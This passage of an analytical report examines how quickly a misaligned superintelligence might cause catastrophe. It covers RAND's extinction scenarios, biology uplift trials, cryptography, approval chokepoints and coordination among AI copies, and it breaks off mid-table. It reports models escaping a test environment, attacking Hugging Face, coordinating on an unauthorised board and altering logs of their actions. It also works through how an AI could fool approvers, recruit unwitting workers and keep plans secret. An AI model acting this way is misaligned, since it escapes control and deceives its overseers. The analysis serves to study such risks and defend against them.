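Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives other estimates for the same six months, from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China. Even if the world makes 100,000 this year, reaching a million a year would take more than three doublings.

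Most of these robots also do little that would keep an AI running. Counterpoint, another market researcher, counted just over 22,000 robots (杨, 2026, *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). More than 60 per cent went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. About 4,000 went to manufacturing (13 per cent) and warehouses (5 per cent).

Counting only humanoid robots may understate what robots can do, because factories mostly use other kinds. McGrew thinks that one or two robot arms with cameras would be enough for most factory tasks, and that existing arms are precise enough for 90 per cent of them. But these arms are inflexible. An automated production line takes about half a year to set up and may become useless when the shape of a part changes, whereas a person can learn a new factory job in a day. McGrew's company aims to cut the time to adapt a line to a week. If AI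 can solve this problem with better software, existing robots could become much more useful without anyone building new ones.

### Getting people to do the work

An AI would not need robots at first if people did its physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect humans to build the first advanced robots, with AI designing them and managing the workers. In Binder's model of the early boom, more people might work in factories than before, because physical work would pay better.

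Lee doubts that an AI could win people over for a secret project. It would need accomplices who kept working for months or years without telling friends and family, and it would have no friends of its own and could not meet anyone in person. This is a good objection to a plan that depends on loyal conspirators, but most work does not require loyalty. Most of the people the government paid to build the Manhattan Project's plants did not know what the plants were for.

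An AI could similarly hire electricians to build a data centre or order parts from an engineering firm, and none of them would need to know its goal. But it would first need money and a company to act through, and banks, landlords and inspectors might ask questions. Recruiting workers and putting up buildings would take months. Binder compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand, so current AIs are some way from managing an industrial business alone. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at it.

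An AI would avoid most of these obstacles if people willingly put it in charge of an existing company or public service. It would then have a workforce, suppliers and a payroll from the first day, and its instructions would look like ordinary management. It would still need those workers and would have good reason to treat them well enough to keep them, but it could also have them build the robots that would replace them.

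## Harm by means that already exist

An AI avoids most of the delays in invention and manufacturing if it can use something that people have already built. Governments tested nuclear warhead designs decades ago and keep warheads in stockpiles, so using one would require no more experiments and no new factory. Dangerous pathogens exist in laboratories, and computers already run power grids and water systems. Using such existing means is the first of Luuk's routes, and it puts k in the earlier formula close to 1. The risk is then close to c, the chance that the AI gains control fast.

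The AI would still have to get past locks, passwords, approvals and the people who give them. These might delay it for anywhere from an afternoon to years, depending on the system.

### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI that set out to kill every human could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using three threats that people already worry about.

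| Scenario | Main obstacle to killing everyone | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and too spread out | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves | Extinction is possible, but its likelihood is unknown |
| Geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate) | Production would be enormous and hard to hide | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

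Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the team expects that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Carbon dioxide could not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could. An AI would therefore need to make somewhat less of these gases than the world makes of plastic in a year.

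Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
- the ability to keep running without people, since it would have to hunt down survivors after society collapsed

The results are less reassuring than the summary that extinction would be "very hard" suggests. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called the geoengineering scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" and noted that an attacker could combine several methods.

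RAND studied whether extinction was possible, not how quickly it could happen, but its three scenarios differ greatly in speed. Missiles arrive within an hour, a pandemic takes weeks or months to spread, and producing that much gas would probably take years. RAND considers missiles, the fastest method, the least able to kill everyone, and none of the three would cause extinction within days.

### Extinction and lesser catastrophes

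An AI can fall short of human extinction, which is RAND's test, and still cause the worst disaster in history. Killing 90 per cent of humanity would leave about 800 million people, roughly as many as were alive in 1750. This report counts that as a catastrophic action, along with a permanent takeover that killed hardly anyone, and either would be easier for an AI to achieve than extinction.

| Outcome | Who is left | What the AI would need |
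|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | All four of RAND's requirements |
| Mass death | Survivors, perhaps with working governments | Control of one sufficiently dangerous system, and secrecy until it acts |
| Permanent takeover | Most people, under the AI's control | Lasting control of key systems, and people to keep them running |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, similarly objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the Dutch population. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

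The Rotterdam figure leaves out the invasion, however. German troops were already deep inside the Netherlands, and Dutch soldiers had been dying for days. The example shows how few civilians an army may have to kill before a country surrenders, but an AI would first need something that worked like an army. The Observatory's other objection is stronger. RAND had no particular reason to think a superintelligence would keep to three known methods, so the study cannot put an upper limit on the danger.

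The survivors' condition also matters. They can fight back and rebuild if governments, farms and hospitals still work, but otherwise the next drought or epidemic could wipe out a population that would once have coped with it. The RAND researchers acknowledge this danger.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Among existing kinds of weapon, people worry most that AI will put biological ones within reach of more people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had almost no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic,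 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and so did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. People with AI reached slightly more of the intermediate steps on average. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

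So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Novices gained much more from AI on computer-based biology problems than in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast suggests that the hard part for the laboratory group was doing the manual work and recognising when the AI was wrong.

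This evidence has limited bearing on a superintelligence. The models in the trial are several generations old and often gave wrong answers. They could only advise beginners, whereas a superintelligence could hire or deceive trained staff, or operate automated equipment. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But they also supplied the materials and the laboratory, which anyone outside the trial would have to obtain without attracting attention. The trial is good evidence that knowing a procedure is not enough to carry it out, and an AI without a body would need some way to get the physical work done.

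### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic tests its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons.

The line between CB-1 and CB-2 is close to the one between existing means and new inventions. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that a new model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that judgement but doubts that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability before it happens.

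The CB-1 judgement does not contradict the trial, which used weaker models and measured how many people succeeded within eight weeks. But the judgement that a model "could meaningfully help" is about what the model can do, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of this size with late-2026 models.

In September, Anthropic disclosed that several scientists and state-backed research groups had used Claude for potentially dangerous biological research, according to Leong (2026) in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*.

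### Trial and error at computer speed

Someone looking for a flaw in a program can run a copy of it, try something, see at once whether it worked and start again. A single laboratory test might take a month. If each attempt on the program takes a second, one computer can make about 2.6 million attempts in that time, and a thousand computers can make about 2.6 billion.

An attacker who has a copy of the software can do all this in private. The advantage shrinks when the target runs software that nobody outside has seen, because the attacker must then experiment on the live system and may set off alarms.

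Two records from September 2026 show how much AI can speed up technical work of this kind, and where speed stops helping. RSA, a widely used type of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can work out which two prime numbers multiply to give a very large public number. Cryptographers measure progress in factoring such numbers with a published list of challenge numbers. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number on 3 September. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

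Claude adapted existing software to run on graphics chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the calculation took ten days and about 30 years of chip time, or roughly 1,100 chips running at once. The chips would otherwise have been idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

The keys that protect most websites and files have 2,048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring one by the same method would be about 35 billion times as hard. That is about a trillion years of chip time, or 100,000 years on ten million chips, and better engineering alone will not reduce it to a practical length.

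A superintelligent AI might cause harm through new mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They say that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. So encryption may protect secrets less well than engineers thought.

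### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had loosened their usual restrictions and given them no direct access to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw and used it to get out of the test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI (2026), all the evidence suggests that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

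The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports the findings of METR's investigation into the attack. About 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and some models tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes at around the same time.

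This is some of the most useful evidence on the question of speed. The models were far from superintelligent, yet within days they turned their capability into a small amount of power that nobody had meant them to have. Investigators took much longer to understand the attack than the agents took to carry it out. People thought one or two agents were responsible until METR published its figure in late August, more than a month later.

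The incident also shows that defenders can stop such an attack. Hugging Face's staff and their own AI agents detected the intruders and stopped them, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. However, the models were trying to get test answers and had little reason to damage anything or stay hidden for long, whereas a more capable AI with a larger goal might have waited before acting.

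### How much damage computers could do, and how long repairs would take

Computer failures are often quick to fix. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by operating switches manually. In July 2024 a faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Most of the machines were working again within about a week.

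Other damage lasts longer. Replacing heavy equipment wrecked in an attack may take months or years, and stolen secrets can't be made secret again. Weak encryption is slow to replace because it is built into so many systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have known about the new weaknesses longer than almost anyone, expect to finish moving their own systems to safer methods in the first half of 2027. This is much faster than they had planned, which was to take several years, but an attacker who found the same weaknesses could act before they finish. Organisations with older equipment and fewer engineers will presumably take longer.

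The replacements, which use mathematics meant to withstand future quantum computers and are known as post-quantum cryptography, may need replacing too. In November Anthropic showed outside cryptographers a new theoretical attack on part of post-quantum cryptography. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), they judge the attack far from practical but advise engineers to design systems whose encryption methods can be changed quickly.

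The Ukrainian engineers and the owners of the crashed computers also had an advantage that might not last. Nobody kept breaking things while they made repairs. Suppose an AI disables a share a of the working systems each day, and people restore a share b of the broken ones. The share out of action then settles at

a / (a + b)

If the AI disables 10 per cent of working systems each day and people restore 40 per cent of disabled ones, the share that is down settles at a fifth. If people restore only 2 per cent a day, it settles at five sixths. The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why the speed of repair matters as much as the strength of the attack. People also repair more slowly when the tools they need, such as telephones and electricity, have failed too.

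A cyberattack would kill mostly indirectly, by cutting off power to hospitals or clean water and food deliveries to cities. A great many people might die if whole countries went without these for months, but people would ration, improvise and go back to manual controls, as the Ukrainian engineers did. An AI acting only through computers therefore seems more likely to gain control than to kill most people, and its control might last only until people cut the power or rebuilt the systems.

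The danger is much greater if an AI can reach physical systems through computers. RAND's nuclear scenario includes an AI that gains unauthorised control of the systems around nuclear weapons, and another that deceives the people in charge of the weapons. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used this idea in an exercise where participants, playing senior American officials, had to respond to an AI that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems.

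### The strongest case for an early catastrophe

Causing a catastrophe with means that already exist would require less of an AI than any other route. The argument that a superintelligence could act within weeks is strongest here. The Hugging Face incident has already settled one disputed point in its favour by showing that AI systems can break out of a test and into another company's network without anyone telling them to.

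Whether a break-in could lead to mass death or lasting control is much less certain. No published evidence shows that the most dangerous physical systems are as easy to reach as a technology company's servers. Some need several people to act together or have no connection to outside networks. An attack that fails halfway also reveals the attacker, which matters more if the AI relies on human-run data centres.

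Critics of the focus on superintelligence argue instead that none of this requires it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts worry about two broad paths to catastrophe: people turning powerful AI into a weapon and people losing control of it. An existing pathogen or a vulnerable power grid is dangerous on both paths. If today's models can help with a known weapon, the danger has already begun and will grow with each new model, whether or not superintelligence arrives.

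That is right, but it makes an early catastrophe more likely. The weapons have existed for decades and nobody has used them to kill most of humanity, probably in part because few people have the motive, the skill and the access to do so. AI could supply the skill to people who have the motive, and a misaligned superintelligence might have both itself.

People can therefore start on defences now. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, all of which would also help against human attackers and natural disasters. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers would get a less restricted version of its new model, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did and fix them.

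Some of these defences would hold up better than others against an attacker far cleverer than the people who designed them. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour fails if the attacker finds a way to look innocent, and human experts missed the newly found weaknesses in encryption for years. But nobody can launch a dismantled warhead, and a valve that only turns by hand can't be opened without someone there to turn it.

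## Institutions, rivals and other AIs as sources of delay

Banks, regulators, hospital committees and competing companies, like physical barriers, can delay an AI, often without meaning to. How much they would slow a superintelligence depends on whether it can bypass them.

### Four speed limits

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages, each with its own speed limit.

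| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as the language model | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products with it | Learning from real use where mistakes are costly, and know-how that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Habits and ways of working |
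| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess in hours because losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved by collecting experience, but they took more than two decades because a crash can kill someone. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

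Narayanan and Kapoor expect the riskiest uses of AI to spread most slowly. They listed about 50 ways in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used a transformer. Even generative AI, which 40 per cent of American adults used in August 2024, took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

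Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution would also protect people from a misaligned AI. If a shopping robot stole paperclips because its owner told it to hurry, no one would let it run a factory. But a cleverer AI could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. They treat such deception as an engineering problem and say developers can test for it with the help of other AIs.

One of their own examples weakens the claim about risky uses. Epic, a company that makes software for hospital records, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), it did no better than chance on data from before patients had tests or treatment. Yet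 The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017, and that it did not need a review by the Food and Drug Administration. Hospitals can evidently be slow to adopt advanced methods and still install a tool that nobody has tested properly.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect a fast take-off, answered Narayanan and Kapoor's essay point by point in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their main objection is that the essay looks at the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest will set the pace. In July 2025, for example, an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler". Its owner took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

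The reply also argues that people now hand work to AI without waiting for their institutions. It cites surveys in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62 per cent of programmers used AI to help write code, and 51 per cent of government employees used it daily or several times a week. Among legal professionals, use rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing.

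The forecasters point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, while self-driving cars needed decades. They conclude that the cars took so long because AI learns inefficiently from experience, and that this could improve. This is a good answer for delays caused by slow learning, but it doesn't address those caused by laws or committees. The forecasters do, however, expect a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies into cutting red tape.

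Their scenario needs only three adopters: the AI companies, the government and the military. Ordinary firms could take 30 years to reorganise without delaying it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities, so they say little about one of these adopters.

### "Deployment is not diffusion"

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that having access to a tool is different from using it for important work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on a given day. Most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe their notes. Only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The gap between 12 and 76 per cent suggests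 that the surveys covered different questions or different doctors, and neither figure shows how often doctors followed the AI's advice.

Slow diffusion of AI is much better evidence that the economy will change slowly than that we are safe from a takeover. AI will not make a hospital more productive until staff change how they work. But a hostile AI needs only a connection to the hospital's systems, which it has as soon as the hospital switches the software on, even if the doctors ignore it.

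The restatement also says that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample, because OpenAI's models broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them. But the attack doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's more general claim that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that redesigned itself would still face the same passwords and laws, though it might be better at getting past them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

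That concession has since become more prominent. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks with the past. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take that possibility seriously and are setting up regular tests for it. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. The three still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of transformation.

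*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that AI must therefore keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### Adoption in firms, hospitals and AI companies

Adoption by 2026 was very uneven, so each side can cite evidence for its view. In ordinary firms it had started slowly. *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, a blog post that collects survey results from 2025, reports that most companies' AI agents were still pilots or experiments. A quarter of chief information officers had launched something, and 40 per cent did not expect to have agents in regular use until 2026 or later. In November 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), still described people as taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

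AI companies are at the other extreme. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites Anthropic's statement in May that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. In *Where I stand on RSI*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) observes that only a few organisations, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, have thousands of agents working at once. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that the companies that matter most for take-off adopt AI first.

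Hospitals fall somewhere between the two. Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace* describes Epic's conference in August 2026, where hospital technology chiefs no longer argued about whether generative AI was more than a demonstration. Tom Bentley, who runs technology at Ohio State University's medical centre, said that Epic was "cranking out new functionality" and that everyone in his job was wondering how to adopt it faster. Hospitals were still adopting new features more slowly than Epic released them, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But they saw this delay as a problem to fix, which makes it a poor safeguard.

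### Chokepoints

Slow adoption is mostly accidental, but a chokepoint can be deliberate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment, a physical key, or a call to a known number to confirm an order. Luuk's simulation in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* tests how much such steps slow an agent down. In the simulation, ten of the 100 potentially useful ideas need an approval that takes much longer than an ordinary test, and Luuk chose the ten that most other ideas depend on. The agents know about the delays and put off the slow steps where they can.

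In the digital setting, the approvals raise the regular agent's time by 62 per cent and the superintelligent agent's by 390 per cent, which cuts its advantage from 8.6 to 2.8 times. The approvals cost the superintelligent agent fewer extra units of time than the regular one, 41 against 56. They hurt it more in proportion because it wastes so little time elsewhere. If both agents simply waited d units for approval, the advantage would be

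(90 + d) / (10.5 + d)

which is 4.9 when d is 10 and 1.7 when d is 100. However clever the faster agent is, a long enough queue makes the two nearly equal. In the physical setting the tests already take so long that approvals matter less, and the advantage falls only from 8.9 to 5.5 times.

Reducing an AI's speed advantage does not by itself make anyone safer. Suppose an AI needs ten one-second digital tests, and four of these steps also need an approval that takes a day. The approvals lengthen the work from ten seconds to four days and eliminate the AI's advantage over a slower agent, but four days is still fast by Luuk's own standard. The approvals would prevent a fast catastrophe only if they took weeks, or if the people giving them used the time to notice something wrong and refuse.

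In the simulation, approvers always agree after a delay, which makes real chokepoints look weaker than they are. But the simulation also overstates their strength, because the agent can't forge an approval, bribe the approver or find another route. It therefore shows the effect of delay alone and doesn't test whether a superintelligence would accept the delay.

### Removing, deceiving and bypassing

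Companies have a commercial reason to remove approval steps, because each step makes a product slower. Luuk acknowledges this pressure, and Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They expect that if a person must approve every action an AI takes, the person will end up approving actions without examining them, or a less careful competitor will win the business. They prefer checks that take less time, such as audits, alarms for unusual behaviour, giving each system only the access it needs, and automatic cut-offs like the ones stock exchanges introduced after the sudden crash of 2010.

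A cautious company can still do well against its competitors. Among the companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had the strongest reputation for safety and did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But it is easy to see who is to blame for a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue over which harms the companies caused and regulators have been slow to act. When an approval step prevents a disaster, nobody sees the disaster it prevented, so a company under pressure may well drop the step.

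An AI could also deceive the people who give approvals, and experiments have already shown that AI can persuade people into costly mistakes when little is at stake. Luuk would arrange approvals so that deceiving any one person is not enough. Suppose an AI has an independent 30 per cent chance of fooling each of three people and needs all three, so that it succeeds 2.7 per cent of the time. If it can try 100 times without consequences, its chance of at least one success rises to 94 per cent. If each failed attempt has a 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Requiring three approvers therefore gives little protection against repeated attempts unless someone investigates the failures.

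The approvers also have to be independent. If all three read the same forged report, or ask the same AI model to summarise the request, one deception may fool them all, which would return the risk to 30 per cent.

The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary security would hold up against a superintelligent opponent. It quotes a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but Mossad will find another way in. Spy agencies therefore don't rely on security barriers alone and work hard to make sure their own staff are loyal. The forecasters conclude that once an AI is far more capable than people, its goals matter more than the barriers around it.

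The comparison is fair for software barriers, where the claim that every complex system has a fatal flaw is most plausible. It is weaker for simple physical barriers. Even Mossad needs agents on the spot to turn a key in a locked room, and an AI would need people or robots there. Luuk's argument is weakest where there is no such barrier, as with money transfers at machine speed or a stolen password that lets its holder reconfigure a data centre. In these cases, the damage could be complete before anyone knew that a decision was needed.

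### Whether copies would work together

A single AI with one task may be easy to contain, but a million copies run by one company could help one another past the barriers. To take over, the copies would have to agree on an aim, divide up the work and stay unnoticed.

Copies of one model would probably find it easier to conspire than humans do. If their goals come from training, they all have the same goals. Each copy can predict the others by working out what it would do in their place, so they may need few messages to settle on a plan. They can also exchange information much faster than people talk. Human plots often fail because someone gets frightened, changes sides or wants a larger share, but these problems might not arise among the copies.

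Identical minds can still be rivals if each wants something for itself, as when two twins each want the whole inheritance. Copies of an AI that each wanted to finish their own task, or to keep themselves running, could compete for the same chips. Copies also have different instructions and see different information, so one may think the moment to act has come while another does not.

A plan shared among copies of an AI gets harder to keep secret as the number of copies grows, unless they think alike. If each of 1,000 copies independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving the plan away, it stays secret 37 per cent of the time. With 10,000 copies, it stays secret about once in 22,000 tries. But if every copy would make the same choice, adding copies doesn't make a leak more likely. Real copies would fall somewhere between these two cases, but nobody knows where.

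Experiments with language models give mixed results on whether copies cooperate. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had copies of a single model play a game in which one player could give up some resources and another would receive double the amount. The best performers carried over to the next generation, and new players learned from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate and accumulated resources, while groups of GPT-4o did not. Being copies was not enough to make the models cooperate, although these are old models and the game gave them little reason to think of the other players as copies.

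Groups of agents also fail at ordinary teamwork. Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), studied records of several popular systems in which language models work together, and identified 14 kinds of failure. Agents ignored what others told them, withheld information that others needed and stopped without checking the result. Many of these failures seem to come from poor system design and models that were not very capable, so better models will probably make fewer of them.

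The strongest evidence from 2026 is again the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' unauthorised message board shows that they can share information on a large scale without anyone arranging it. However, the defenders caught them, although people long underestimated how many agents had taken part. Coordination was also easier because the agents were all working on the same kind of test, so the incident does not show that copies with different jobs would abandon those jobs to join a common plan.

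### Defence by other AIs

Hugging Face's own AI agents helped to stop that attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is useful for defence. They argue that defenders often gain more than attackers from the same tools, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws and repair them first. A developer can also examine its model's internal workings, but the model can't examine the minds of the people watching it. Weaker but more reliable AIs could also supervise stronger ones.

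AIs from rival developers might be an even better check. They come from different training runs, so they probably have different goals and blind spots. One company's model has no obvious gain if another company's model seizes the world, and it might lose the chips it runs on. If several such models watched the same network, an intruder would have to deceive or defeat all of them.

The argument assumes that the guards are on the side of people. The AI Futures Project points out that ordinary computer security takes this for granted, because a spam filter is not plotting against its owner. Nobody can be as sure that a superintelligent guard isn't. Two misaligned AIs with different goals might prefer dividing the world between them to leaving people in charge, just as two companies can compete for customers and still fix prices. They would need to trust each other to keep the bargain. This may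 be easier for programs that can inspect each other's code, if they could be certain that the code was genuine.

Slow adoption also makes it harder to use AI for defence. A hospital that takes five years to adopt new software will take about as long to adopt software that protects it. An attacker can use the latest model on the day it appears, so for a while the most cautious institutions may have the weakest defences. In this respect slow adoption helps attackers, though Narayanan and Kapoor usually present it as a reason for calm.

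### If one developer is far ahead

Most of these sources of delay work best when several developers are at about the same level. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) argues that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast take-off, though it also says that two or perhaps three companies were pulling away from the rest in March 2026. Even a close race between them could end in a large lead, because if AI has made research ten times as fast, a company three months ahead has a lead equal to 30 months of progress at today's pace.

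Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two accounts of how AI advances. Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI improving through repeated contact with real users, while the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, describes a superintelligence emerging in relative isolation inside a laboratory. If software research needs no outside users, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay the leading developer's AI. That AI would still need outside users for skills it can learn only from factories, hospitals and courts.

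| Brake | Several developers at a similar level | One developer far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Delays effects on the economy, but not research inside the companies | The same, and outsiders know less about what the AI can do |
| Chokepoints inside the company | Competition encourages developers to drop them | The leader can afford to keep them, if it wants to |
| Chokepoints elsewhere | Approvers can ask a rival's AI for a second opinion | Approvers have only weaker AIs to help them spot a deception |
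| Disagreement among AIs | Models from different companies may report one another | Nearly all the most capable AIs are copies of one model |
| Defence by rival AIs | Attackers and defenders are evenly matched | Defenders are outclassed, except where they have physical control |

A lead has one advantage for safety. A company two years ahead can stop for six months to test its model without losing its position, but a company two weeks ahead cannot. Luuk's simulation leaves out competitive races, so it cannot show whether this benefit outweighs the loss of rival AIs as a check. The benefit depends on the leader knowing that it is ahead and choosing to wait, while the check from rivals would work even if the leader were careless.

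The leader's customers could unintentionally make matters worse. If banks, ministries and power companies all bought the best model available, many of the AIs guarding their systems would be copies of the one that might attack them.

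## The case for gradual capability growth, and what time would buy

One developer is less likely to pull far ahead if AI improves in small steps. The best-known argument that it will improve this way comes from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He reasons that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an AI that could take over the world, somebody will have built one that could almost do it.

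The argument also depends on the weaker AI being valuable and many people trying to build it, both of which Christiano expects. If a developer could raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained an AI that transformed the world without being able to take it over, and made enormous profits in the meantime. The strongest AI would therefore arrive in a world full of AIs nearly as strong, and would have less of an advantage over them than over people. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano says the disagreement is mostly about what happens before powerful AI exists.

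He allows one exception. If people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day become willing, he thinks a sudden take-off is very likely. A ban on automated AI research could therefore lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when it lapsed.

### Measuring a slow take-off

Christiano calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the recent rate.

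*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* uses a simple example to show how little warning such a take-off might give. Total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table shows this with human output fixed at 100.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
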